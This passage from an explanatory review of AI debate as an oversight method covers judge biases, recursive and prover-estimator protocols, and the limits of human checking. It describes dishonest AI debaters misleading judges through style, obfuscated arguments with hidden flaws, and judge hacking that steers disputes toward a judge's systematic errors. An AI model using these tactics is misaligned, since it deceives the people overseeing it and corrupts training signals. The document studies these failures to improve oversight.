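Judges who identified the altered side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%, *p* = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that people discount an argument once they recognise the bias in it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so judges may have been more likely to call a debater biased because they had just rejected that debater. Judges who identified the altered side were about as accurate as the others (52% against 51%).

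Judges who already knew about the bias followed it just as often as those who did not. Judges very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, while those with little familiarity were right 58% of the time. Judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, so keeping only the confident verdicts would not have improved the results.

### An opponent who could not object

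In a real debate, the opponent is supposed to counter a misleading style, for example by telling the judge that the jargon means nothing or that the two options on offer are not the only ones. That could not happen in this experiment, because the team rewrote only one side's text and left the opponent's turns unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the original version, which the judge never saw. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway people even when the other side has a chance to respond, but their debates did not include a response to the altered presentation. Objections from a live opponent might have reduced the shift.

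Both sides in these debates also followed the same template, with the same number of reasons for suspecting one character and clearing the other. If the correct side usually has more and better arguments available, as Heckett and Conitzer suppose, this template removes that advantage. Judges were right in 51.4% of the unaltered debates and 51.5% of the altered ones, about what guessing would produce. In the two later experiments with hidden science-fiction stories, judges were right more than 80% of the time.

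People who are close to guessing are the easiest to sway. A pull of 0.37 in log-odds moves an evenly torn judge's chance of choosing correctly by about 9 percentage points, but it would move a 90% chance by only about 3 points. The shift might therefore be smaller in debates where the evidence clearly favours one side.

The team kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the altered side and none away, and regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from examples of each style that had already worked on an AI judge, and a typical piece of jargon may have less effect. The team also told the debaters to use these styles, so the experiment does not show whether debaters would learn to use them in training.

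The honest side had the altered style as often as the dishonest side, so accuracy was the same in altered and unaltered debates. Accuracy would fall if dishonest debaters used these styles more often or gained more from them. The two sides never had the altered style in the same debate, so the experiment can't show whether the effects would cancel out if they did.

### The advantage of speaking first

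In the unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. Altering the first speaker's style did not raise that share, which was 67%, while altering the second speaker's style split the judges evenly. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so the 71% could easily be off by ten points, but the first speaker's advantage seems to have been at least as large as the effect of style.

Speaking order also affected accuracy. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

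However, the team had the honest debater always speak first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so a difference between the orders could be a difference between the stories. The table compares the stories using data from the appendices. Accuracy covers only the 242 judges whose written explanations the team analysed, and the last column gives the culprit's share of website readers' guilty votes against the two suspects.

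| Story | First speaker accuses | Judges who were right | AI models that were right, unaltered debate | Website readers' votes against the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | Culprit | 72% | 3 of 6 | 84% |
| Diamond necklace | Culprit | 66% | 2 of 6 | 53% |
| Missing briefcase | Rival | 29% | 3 of 6 | 58% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Rival | 51% | 5 of 6 | 86% |

Liu and colleagues write that balancing the order let them estimate its effect without confounding. It removed confounding from the altered styles, which were applied equally to both speakers in each story, but not from the correct answer. The *p*-value for the accuracy gap (below 0.001) was calculated as if each judge were separate evidence, although there were only four stories. The first speaker won clearly in three of them and drew in the fourth. If order made no difference and each story were equally likely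 to lean either way, three or more of the four would lean towards the first speaker almost a third of the time.

Other evidence in the table makes an advantage for the first speaker more likely than a chance difference between the stories, though the size of the advantage is very uncertain. If the first two stories were easier, website readers, who read the stories in full, should have found the culprit more often in those two, but they did about equally well on both pairs. The AI models did worse on the first pair.

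The preference for the first speaker in the detective debates is surprising, because research on legal judgments usually finds the opposite. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which jurors were more likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came last, possibly because they remembered it better. Psychologists call an advantage for later information a recency effect and an advantage for earlier information a primacy effect. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, recency is typical when people decide soon after the last information, and primacy when they decide much later. The judges of the detective debates decided immediately, so they would have been expected to show a recency effect.

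One possible reason is that these judges could reopen earlier turns, so memory mattered less. The first speaker also introduced the case to a judge who knew nothing about it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes how early information can make people attend selectively to what follows, and how mock jurors' tentative verdicts influenced their final ones. If the first account of the party stresses the colonel's movements, a judge may read everything afterwards as evidence about the colonel.

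In some debate experiments, including Michael and colleagues', judges give their view between rounds, and this may alter the verdict. Bessis and colleagues report that asking people for an intermediate rating of a defendant's guilt can change their final rating even when the evidence is the same.

### Swapping the speakers

The simplest way to correct for an order effect is to show half the judges the debate with the speakers reversed. Let *q* be judge accuracy with no order effect, and *d* the advantage of speaking first. Accuracy is *q* + *d* when the honest debater speaks first and *q* − *d* when they speak second, so the average over both orders is *q*. With accuracies of 63% and 41%, *d* is 11 points and *q* is 52%.

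Swapping the speaking order would stop a training process from rewarding debaters for when they speak, but it would not have made these judges accurate. Comparing the verdicts in the two orders would also serve as Kovařík and Carey's check on whether a debate tracks the truth. Swapping requires at least two judges per debate.

Reversing a finished transcript is not quite enough, since a rebuttal makes little sense before the argument it answers. Developers would have to run the debate again in the new order, and the debaters might then argue differently. In *When Order Matters* (2026), several AI models debated in turn with no human judge, and the group's final answer was more accurate when the strongest model spoke first than when it spoke last. That model also influenced the outcome more when it spoke first. Order can therefore affect what debaters say as well as how a judge reads it.

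### Checklists and scoring rubrics

Liu and colleagues also suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict. They borrow the idea partly from the courts. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) argue in *Blinking on the Bench* that trial judges mostly decide by intuition and only sometimes correct it with deliberate reasoning.

In one experiment, legally trained judges read about a schoolteacher who lost his right arm in a road accident, and decided how much compensation to award. Some learned that the teacher's lawyer had demanded $10 million at a failed settlement conference, which should have had no bearing on the award. They awarded $2.21 million on average, compared with $808,000 among judges who heard only that the teacher wanted a significant payment. In another experiment, judges first ruled on a baseless motion claiming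 that a similar case was worth less than $75,000. All but two rejected the motion, but the group's awards were still about 30% lower than those of judges who had not seen it.

In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie and colleagues recommend checklists and tests that require a judge to weigh a fixed list of factors. Liu and colleagues say such measures have made judges' rulings more consistent, but Guthrie and colleagues did not test them on judges. Their closest evidence comes from medicine, where an online reminder system reduced the share of unsafe diagnostic assessments from 45.2% to 32.7%. They also warn that judges may consider only a few of the factors, and that weighing the factors can itself take intuition.

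The detective experiment gives a reason to doubt scoring rubrics. Before using a debate, the team had an AI model score both sides on six criteria from school debating competitions, including evidence and argumentation, and kept the debate only if each side scored at least 27 out of 30. Every argument containing a deliberate fallacy passed. A person might apply the rubric more strictly, but it rewards clear, organised and responsive writing, which a skilled dishonest debater can also produce.

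Guthrie and colleagues also propose keeping misleading material away from whoever decides, for example by having one judge run the settlement conference and another set the damages. The equivalent in a debate might be an editor who removes jargon and padding before the judge reads the arguments. That editor would have to decide what counts as padding, and could remove something that matters.

### Directing judges to the evidence

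Two researchers sorted the judges' written explanations by the main reason given. Judges who relied on physical evidence, such as the dents in the carpet, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that pointing judges towards such evidence might help, but note that the correlation does not prove it.

The correlation depends heavily on which story the judges read. Of the 56 judges who cited physical evidence, 53 had read about the necklace or the quarterback, where the honest debater spoke first and accuracy was highest. Within those two stories, the gap in accuracy shrinks to 77% against 61%. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the others (63% against 76%). The whole advantage comes from the necklace story (85% against 25%), because the heel marks pointed to the culprit and many of the other judges settled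 on the colonel's pockets.

The same advice would help little with the missing briefcase story, because its solution depends on how the suspects behaved, such as a porter forgetting a passenger's name. Judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the altered-style debater 69% of the time.

Advice can work better when experts know which evidence is unreliable and ordinary people don't. In Helm (2021), *Evaluating witness testimony*, 411 people acted as mock jurors in a case that depended on a witness's memory. Many people wrongly think that memory works like a video camera. A direction that trained jurors in how false memories arise improved their knowledge, and their use of it in the case, more than a basic direction did. Helm argues that brief instructions may fail because they state conclusions without enough explanation to displace people's common sense. For most debates, there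 is no equivalent research on which kinds of evidence to trust.

### Flagging risky claims

The online essay *Can we trust the judge* proposes adding a third AI model that looks for claims likely to exploit a human bias. The system would either withhold such a claim or show it with a warning and ask the judge to reconsider. The judge would also rate each claim as true or false, which allows a standard measure of how well someone separates two categories:

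$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is how often a person reports what they are looking for when it is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often they report it when it is absent. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, and *d′* is the difference between the two positions. A *d′* of 0 means the person does no better than guessing, and the proposal treats 1 as moderate ability. In the detective experiment, people reported biased arguing in 55.2% of altered debates and 48.6% of unaltered ones, a *d′* of about 0.17.

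It is unclear whether a model could give such a warning, because skill at predicting people's answers in psychology experiments may not carry over to spotting manipulation in free-form argument. A warning about style could also backfire. In half of the altered debates, the honest debater had the suspicious style, so a judge who heeded the warning would have moved away from the right answer. Warnings raise accuracy only if dishonest debaters use these styles more than honest ones, or if the warning explains what is wrong with the reasoning so that the judge can check it. An opposing debater already has an incentive to give that explanation. Rerunning the experiment and letting the opponent reply to the altered text would show how much this helps.

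## How much of a long argument one person can check

The detective debates and Khan and colleagues' debates all stayed under 1,000 words. A judge can read a debate that short in full and think about every claim. AI systems can write much more, and a careful case for a complicated conclusion may take thousands of steps. The judge can then check only a small part, so the verdict depends on whether the debate leads them to the part that matters.

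### Twenty-five claims in nine minutes

Even a short conversation can contain more claims than a person can check. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Each model followed one of eight instructions, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The instruction to present facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3.

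The researchers used AI models to count the factual claims in the conversations and rate their accuracy, and compared a sample of the results with the work of professional fact-checkers. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. At 25 claims per conversation, a person would hear a new claim roughly every 20 seconds, and nine or ten of them would be wrong.

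The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people more than the accurate ones did. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the amount of information whether or not it was accurate, and a dishonest debater can supply a large amount as easily as an honest one.

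The participants were not judging a debate, though. They had no opponent to point out errors and no reward for finding any, and political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong. An opponent would help a judge find errors but would not necessarily leave the judge with less to check. If Bob answers each of Alice's 25 claims, the judge has 50 statements to consider.

Competitive debating encourages long arguments by penalising a team that leaves any of its opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues wanted the opposite rule, under which a debater wins by exposing a flaw in a single argument, however many the other side has made. With this rule, a debater who makes 25 claims gives the opponent 25 chances to win, and the judge has to settle only one claim. Theorists have worked out the limits of this approach, assuming the judge decides that claim correctly.

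### Splitting a claim until one piece is left

In recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into smaller claims and continue on whichever one they dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. If Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498, a judge who can test one number at a time would have to test a million of them to catch her.

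In the debate, Alice must also say how many of these primes are below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, she is also claiming that there are 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that half too. She can move the error from one half to the other, but she can't remove it, because the halves must add up to her total. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and Alice's claim about it is false. The judge has done some subtraction and checked whether one number is prime. For primes below a billion, the debate would need only ten more rounds.

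The same method can check a long process, such as a simulation. Alice gives the state at the end and the state halfway through, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step. The process must not involve chance, because otherwise Alice could choose a string of outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible in combination, and no single step would look wrong.

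Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a fast computer program, meaning one whose running time grows only moderately as questions get longer. The questions such a program can answer alone form a class called P. If one AI can give the program a proposed solution to check, the range grows to a class called NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to solve. Letting an opponent reply extends the range again, as does each further exchange. When the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go when the number of moves is limited.

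Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge for whom the best play leads to the right answer. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistake in the final check. They presented the theorem as an analogy, which suggests that the judge's ability need not limit what debaters can show.

Arguments in ordinary language are harder to split than numbers. When Barnes and Christiano tested recursive debate with people on physics puzzles, they had to add several rules:

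- To stop debaters from dodging questions, each one had to state a set of claims. The debate then continued on a single disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.
- A debater could make only true claims and still leave a misleading impression. Every round therefore included the question of which answer the claims supported, and the debaters could choose to dispute that.
- A debater who kept returning to the same question could prolong the debate forever, so choosing where to go next cost a small part of a debater's score.

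They also had to change the scoring for uncertain claims. If an honest debater says that something is 98% likely, and a dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest debater will look closer to the truth 98% of the time. The remedy is to score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. If 98% is the correct probability, the average scores are

$$0.98\ln 0.98 + 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx -0.10$$

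for the honest debater and

$$0.98\ln 0.9999 + 0.02\ln 0.0001 \approx -0.18$$

for the dishonest one. The honest debater now does better on average, because the rare surprises cost the overconfident debater so much.

### Pointing to a single step

Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination because a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous early on and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. Cross-examination let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. The copy didn't know which part of the argument the debate had since moved to, so its answers would contradict the debater's unless the debater had settled on one meaning from the start.

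Later theorists use the name for a simpler protocol, in which one debater writes out every step and the other points to one that is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge has to read. They describe a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Each gate takes two inputs, each a 0 or a 1, and produces one output. For a circuit with a million gates, the debate goes as follows:

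1. Alice, who claims that the final output is 0, writes down the output of all million gates.
2. Bob either accepts this or gives the number of one gate. He can choose a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice has written a 1 there.
3. The judge reads the gate number. This takes 20 bits (zeros and ones), because 20 bits can distinguish about a million gates.
4. The judge reads three more bits, which are Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks them against the rule for that type of gate.
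5. If Bob has found an error or a final output of 1, he wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's final output is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong too, so Bob can always win. If she has made no mistakes, he has nothing to point to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. This protocol shows that

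$$\text{Debate Query Complexity} \le \log_2(\text{number of gates}) + 3.$$

For a million gates this is about 23 bits, and for a billion gates it is about 33.

Cross-examination can require much less reading than following an argument down one level at a time. In the level-by-level version, the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing an input that supports their side, until they reach a single bit of the question that the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit per level, plus that last bit. If the million gates form a thousand levels, the judge reads about 1,001 bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination.

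If the answer depends on every bit of a question, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the question's length in bits. Reading bits at random can reduce this by only about three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every problem debate can efficiently settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Making a question a thousand times longer therefore adds only a fixed amount of reading.

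### Why 23 bits can still be a lot of work

A person usually needs far more than 23 bits, or about three typed characters, to judge a step in an argument. The judge of a circuit already knows how the gates connect and which rule each one follows. But a step in a medical argument might be "this patient's kidney function is good enough for the standard dose". To check it, a judge has to find the test result, know what counts as good enough, and understand why it matters for this drug.

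Software is a favourable case for human checking. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI traces the calculation to show that it doesn't, and the reviewer replies that one step relies on an outside library that behaves differently. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer objects that the company's live system runs another version. A person can settle this by looking up the version number, without reading the code, but they still have to know what a version is and why a difference between versions would decide the dispute.

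The count also leaves out everything the judge doesn't read, including the million values that Alice spends time and computing power writing. More importantly, somebody has to turn the question into a circuit. That is possible for counting primes, but there is no agreed circuit for deciding whether a city should build a new hospital. For a question like that, the judge also has to decide whether the steps, if all correct, would establish the conclusion.

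Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts. They also ask how that amount would change if the judge had to consult a person's values instead of a rule. Because the verdict depends on a single check, a judge who makes a mistake there will reach the wrong verdict.

### When neither debater can find the mistake

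Cross-examination works only if the opposing debater can find the faulty step in an argument. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often construct an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a faulty step that neither debater can find.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge for code-breakers. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. It does, and the honest debater can show this with a test that identifies non-primes without finding their factors, plus a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater chooses some number *X* and argues:

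1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that the first or second claim must be false but can't say which, because that would require knowing roughly where the factors are. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range. The dishonest debater also claims that the honest argument must contain a mistake, so the judge sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it is wrong but can't say where. If the judge checks a few steps at random, they will all look right in the honest argument, and almost certainly in the dishonest one too.

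Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that proving the test correct is much easier than finding the factors. An honest debater who could find no mistake in such a proof would have good reason to trust it. The problem was harder to dismiss in their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied, including puzzles about icebergs and a train on a circular track. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, but otherwise has only about an even chance of being true. The debater then supports this claim with others chosen in the same way. Repeating this produces an argument that rests on many substantial claims, some of them false, and nobody knows which.

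A judge can't recognize a dishonest argument by its length, because honest ones were long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments, and each had about 20 to 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. At the end of some branches, the debaters differed by only a few percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest one.

In a 1,000-step argument with one hidden mistake, an opponent who points to a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If the debaters could check every step, they could write out the whole argument and have an AI model trained to imitate a human judge go through it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might let people trust arguments too large for a person to follow, but only if the arguments are small enough for random checks to find a mistake, or if a few mistakes don't affect the conclusion.

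They thought that many important decisions would not meet either condition. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more conclusions than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence may come from long experience. An AI model may reach conclusions in a similar way, and the explanation it could give a person might look nothing like how it reached them.

### Writing out the whole argument

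One response is to require an argument that the honest debater can search for mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater, Alice, has to write out her full argument in steps that a person could check. Her opponent, Bob, can find a mistake without solving a hard problem, because he goes through the steps one by one, predicts what a person would say about each, and points to one that a person would reject.

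Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, in their debate setup, the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. They also proved versions of this result for human judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question.

One example is an AI drafting a legal contract. A misplaced comma has cost companies millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but no expert has time to read every draft produced in training. With debate, an expert would read only the few sentences per contract that the two AI systems disagree about.

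The protocol works only if an AI can write the argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's reasoning is short. In the software example, the author of the code would need to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Recursive debate avoids this work by expanding only the part in dispute, but it lets a dishonest debater hide a mistake.

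### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

Prover-estimator debate, the other response, keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate has five steps:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim at issue is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives the probability that each of these is true.
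4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that claim, and the process repeats.
5. When the claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true.

In the last round, Alice's score is

$$a\,(h - p),$$

where *p* is Bob's probability, *h* is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 if not, and *a* is 1 if Alice said that Bob's figure was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she accepted it. If Bob gives a true claim only a 30% chance and Alice says that this is too low, she earns 0.7. If he gives it 90%, she earns 0.1. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's old probability with what his new ones imply, so he loses points for contradicting himself. Later rounds count for more, so that an honest Alice can recover earlier losses when the judge finally decides.

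Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, nine of them true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Under the older rules, Bob had to pick out the false claim and would usually fail. Under the newer rules, he can instead give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to show that one of these probabilities is badly wrong, but she can't, because she doesn't know which claim is false. She will most likely choose a true claim, for which Bob is only 10 points off. If she uses the same trick in the next round, he will be only about one point off.

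Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this on average without using too much more computing power than Alice. For an honest Alice to win as well, two conditions must hold. She must be able to answer correctly every smaller claim that comes up, and the argument must be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims never cause a large change in the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of turning out differently, then

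$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

In their example, 200 out of 300 studies show that a drug works, and 50 of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so *ρ* is 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that the majority disappears is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the proof always contains a wrong step and fails.

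The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to fail, because Bob can still beat false arguments. They suggest that AI systems could write mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, such as Lean, and use prover-estimator debate for claims based on uncertain evidence.

The protocol has other drawbacks. Its guarantee is about averages, so the rewards favour correct answers over many debates, but the judge's verdict can be wrong in any one of them. Bob's estimated workload grows about eightfold with each additional claim in a split, so a split into ten would multiply it by roughly a billion. The first preprint's main theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

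| Protocol | What the debaters do | What the judge checks | What the honest debater needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | One splits a claim, and the other picks the part that is wrong | One small claim | To know which part is wrong |
| Cross-examination | One writes out every step, and the other points to one | One step | To find the wrong step |
| Doubly-efficient debate | As in cross-examination, but a person could check every step | A fixed number of steps | An argument short enough to write out in full |
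| Prover-estimator debate | One splits a claim, the other gives probabilities, and the first disputes one of them | One small claim | Correct answers to the smaller claims and a stable argument |

### Judges who each see one step

All of these protocols assume that a person can judge a step without reading the rest of the argument. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with quotations from the review, or with smaller claims that each had their own quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Neither expert could add explanations.

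Each judge saw a single step and said how likely the claim was, given the evidence shown for it. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their answers. They accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. The analysis used 2,722 judgements of 49 claims, of which 24 were true.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
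|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 | 0 |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 9 | 2 |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations, one step per judge | 69% | 10 | 1 |

The first two rows include a couple of extra claims. Judges who saw only the claim did little better than the roughly 51% they would have scored by rejecting every claim. The other figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose each row's rule for combining answers after seeing the data. With three other rules, accuracy in the last row ranged from 55% to 67%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The data don't show whether splitting the argument into smaller claims was better than just giving quotations.

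Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard for a true claim to be accepted. If a group correctly accepts each sound step 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a sound four-step argument only 41% of the time. Debate has an advantage here because the judge has to decide only the disputed step.

Ought then looked at individual mistakes, using a simpler rule that accepted nine of the false claims. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the film was political, that its politics caused controversy, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert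 couldn't point out the gap, because no quotation could show that something was missing. The honest writer in the spaceship question had the same problem with the bounty hunters.

Quotations also lost their meaning when judges saw them alone. One expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists, quoting a line from a review that called them "rich kids angry at their parents". The reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review showed this, for example by mentioning that one of them had finished college, but these clues were too spread out for the second expert to fit them into a 200-character quotation.

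The second expert in Ought's experiment could only quote, so the experiment tests whether people can judge isolated steps, but not how well they would do with an opponent who could explain what was wrong. Ought planned to let the second expert make claims too, which is closer to debate. Irving and colleagues thought that a judge who sees only a few statements at a time could still settle hard questions in theory, but they suspected that people would find judging this way unnatural and make more mistakes.

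### Evidence that has to be weighed together

Some conclusions don't depend on any single step, and Ought's judges rejected several true claims because the evidence for them was spread out. For example, one review praised a film by describing its heroine's string of small humiliations. A judge can't tell from any single sentence that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly positive.

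Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They also wanted debaters to say how confident they were in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. This approach works well if the pieces of evidence add up, because the debaters can split the total as they would split a count of primes. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it would work in general.

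Checking pieces of evidence separately can miss errors when the evidence overlaps. Two witnesses might each give a convincing account of an accident after reading the same newspaper report. Each account may accurately report what the witness believes, so a judge who checked them separately would find nothing wrong. The error is in counting them as independent. An opponent can point this out, but the judge still has to decide how much the second account adds to the first, and splitting the accounts into smaller pieces won't settle that. In the drug example, too, the judge has to agree that counting studies is a sensible way to reach a conclusion before anyone can debate the count.

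### Concepts the judge doesn't understand

A judge can sometimes check a step without knowing what the words mean. In the example of the enormous proof, Irving and colleagues imagined that the debaters narrow their dispute to four statements from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics:

1. The free functor is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
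4. There is only one free functor.

If both debaters accept the first three statements and Alice calls the fourth a lie, a judge who knows basic logic but no category theory can see that the fourth follows from them. Alice can't then reject one of the first three, because she claimed that the fourth was the first mistake. But if a statement uses a word in a slightly different sense from the others, the argument may look just as logical, and the judge has to rely on the opponent to notice.

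This kind of checking works only for concepts that people can apply by fixed rules. Irving and colleagues observed that human reasoning often uses concepts nobody can reduce to rules, such as whether a treatment is worth its side effects. They also worried that sophisticated arguments might need methods of reasoning the judge has never learned. For example, someone who doesn't understand probability may be unable to follow an argument that correctly combines uncertain evidence. The debater would first have to convince them that the method is sound, and might not succeed.

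Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance on a question that is too hard to settle and successfully defends that answer. For example, in a debate with room for 100 moves about who would win a long game, Alice can say that the game will take too long to decide, and the debaters then play it. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that she was wrong, and otherwise she has justified her answer. This reward has to be limited, because debate would be useless if a debater could always win by arguing that nobody can be certain of anything. Developers would notice that failure, but they might not notice if a debater gave a confident answer to a question that was too hard and the opponent couldn't prove that it was.

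## What happens when debaters find a judge's recurring mistakes

Protocols such as cross-examination reduce the judge's work to a single step, so the verdict depends on the judge getting that step right. Every judge makes some mistakes, and how much harm these do depends on whether they are random or systematic. A judge who makes a random mistake would probably answer correctly on another try, but a systematic mistake comes back whenever the judge faces the same kind of step.

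### Why repeated checks remove only some mistakes

Suppose a judge gets 10% of steps wrong at random. If five such judges check a step independently and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong only when at least three of them err. The probability of this is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.9\%.$$

Nine judges would bring the error rate below 0.1%. If judges err at random, developers can make the result as reliable as they want by paying for more checks.

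Now suppose a judge makes no random mistakes but always gives the wrong answer on 10 out of 1,000 kinds of step. If a tester samples all the kinds equally, the judge will be 99% accurate, which looks much better than 90%. But asking the judge again about any of those 10 kinds will produce the same wrong answer, and adding more judges helps only if they don't share the mistake. Experts sometimes share mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, without good evidence. A majority vote among them would have confirmed the mistake. Experiments and new theory eventually corrected it, but a debate verdict can be used for training without any such test.

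The 99% figure also assumes that nobody chooses which steps the judge sees, but in a debate the debaters choose them. If dishonest debaters steer half of all disputes to the kinds of step the judge gets wrong, the judge's accuracy falls to 49.5%, and if they steer every dispute there, it falls to zero.

Both sides of a debate can steer. A dishonest debater who writes out an argument has to put an error somewhere, just as Alice could move her miscounted prime from one half of the numbers to the other but could not get rid of it. She can put the error in a step that the judge will wrongly accept. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument can look for a correct step that the judge will wrongly reject. If the steps of sound arguments fall evenly across the 1,000 kinds, an argument with *n* steps contains at least one of the bad kinds with probability

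$$1-0.99^{\,n},$$

which is 18% for 20 steps and 63% for 100. An honest debater who knows the judge's weak spots might find another route to the same conclusion, but there may not be one.

### How training finds the weak spots

Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's recurring mistakes instead of by being right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) called for solutions to the problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a judge has to be accurate on the worst claims a debater could introduce, not just average ones. Carro and colleagues concede that their own experiment measured only average performance, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for ones that people misjudge.

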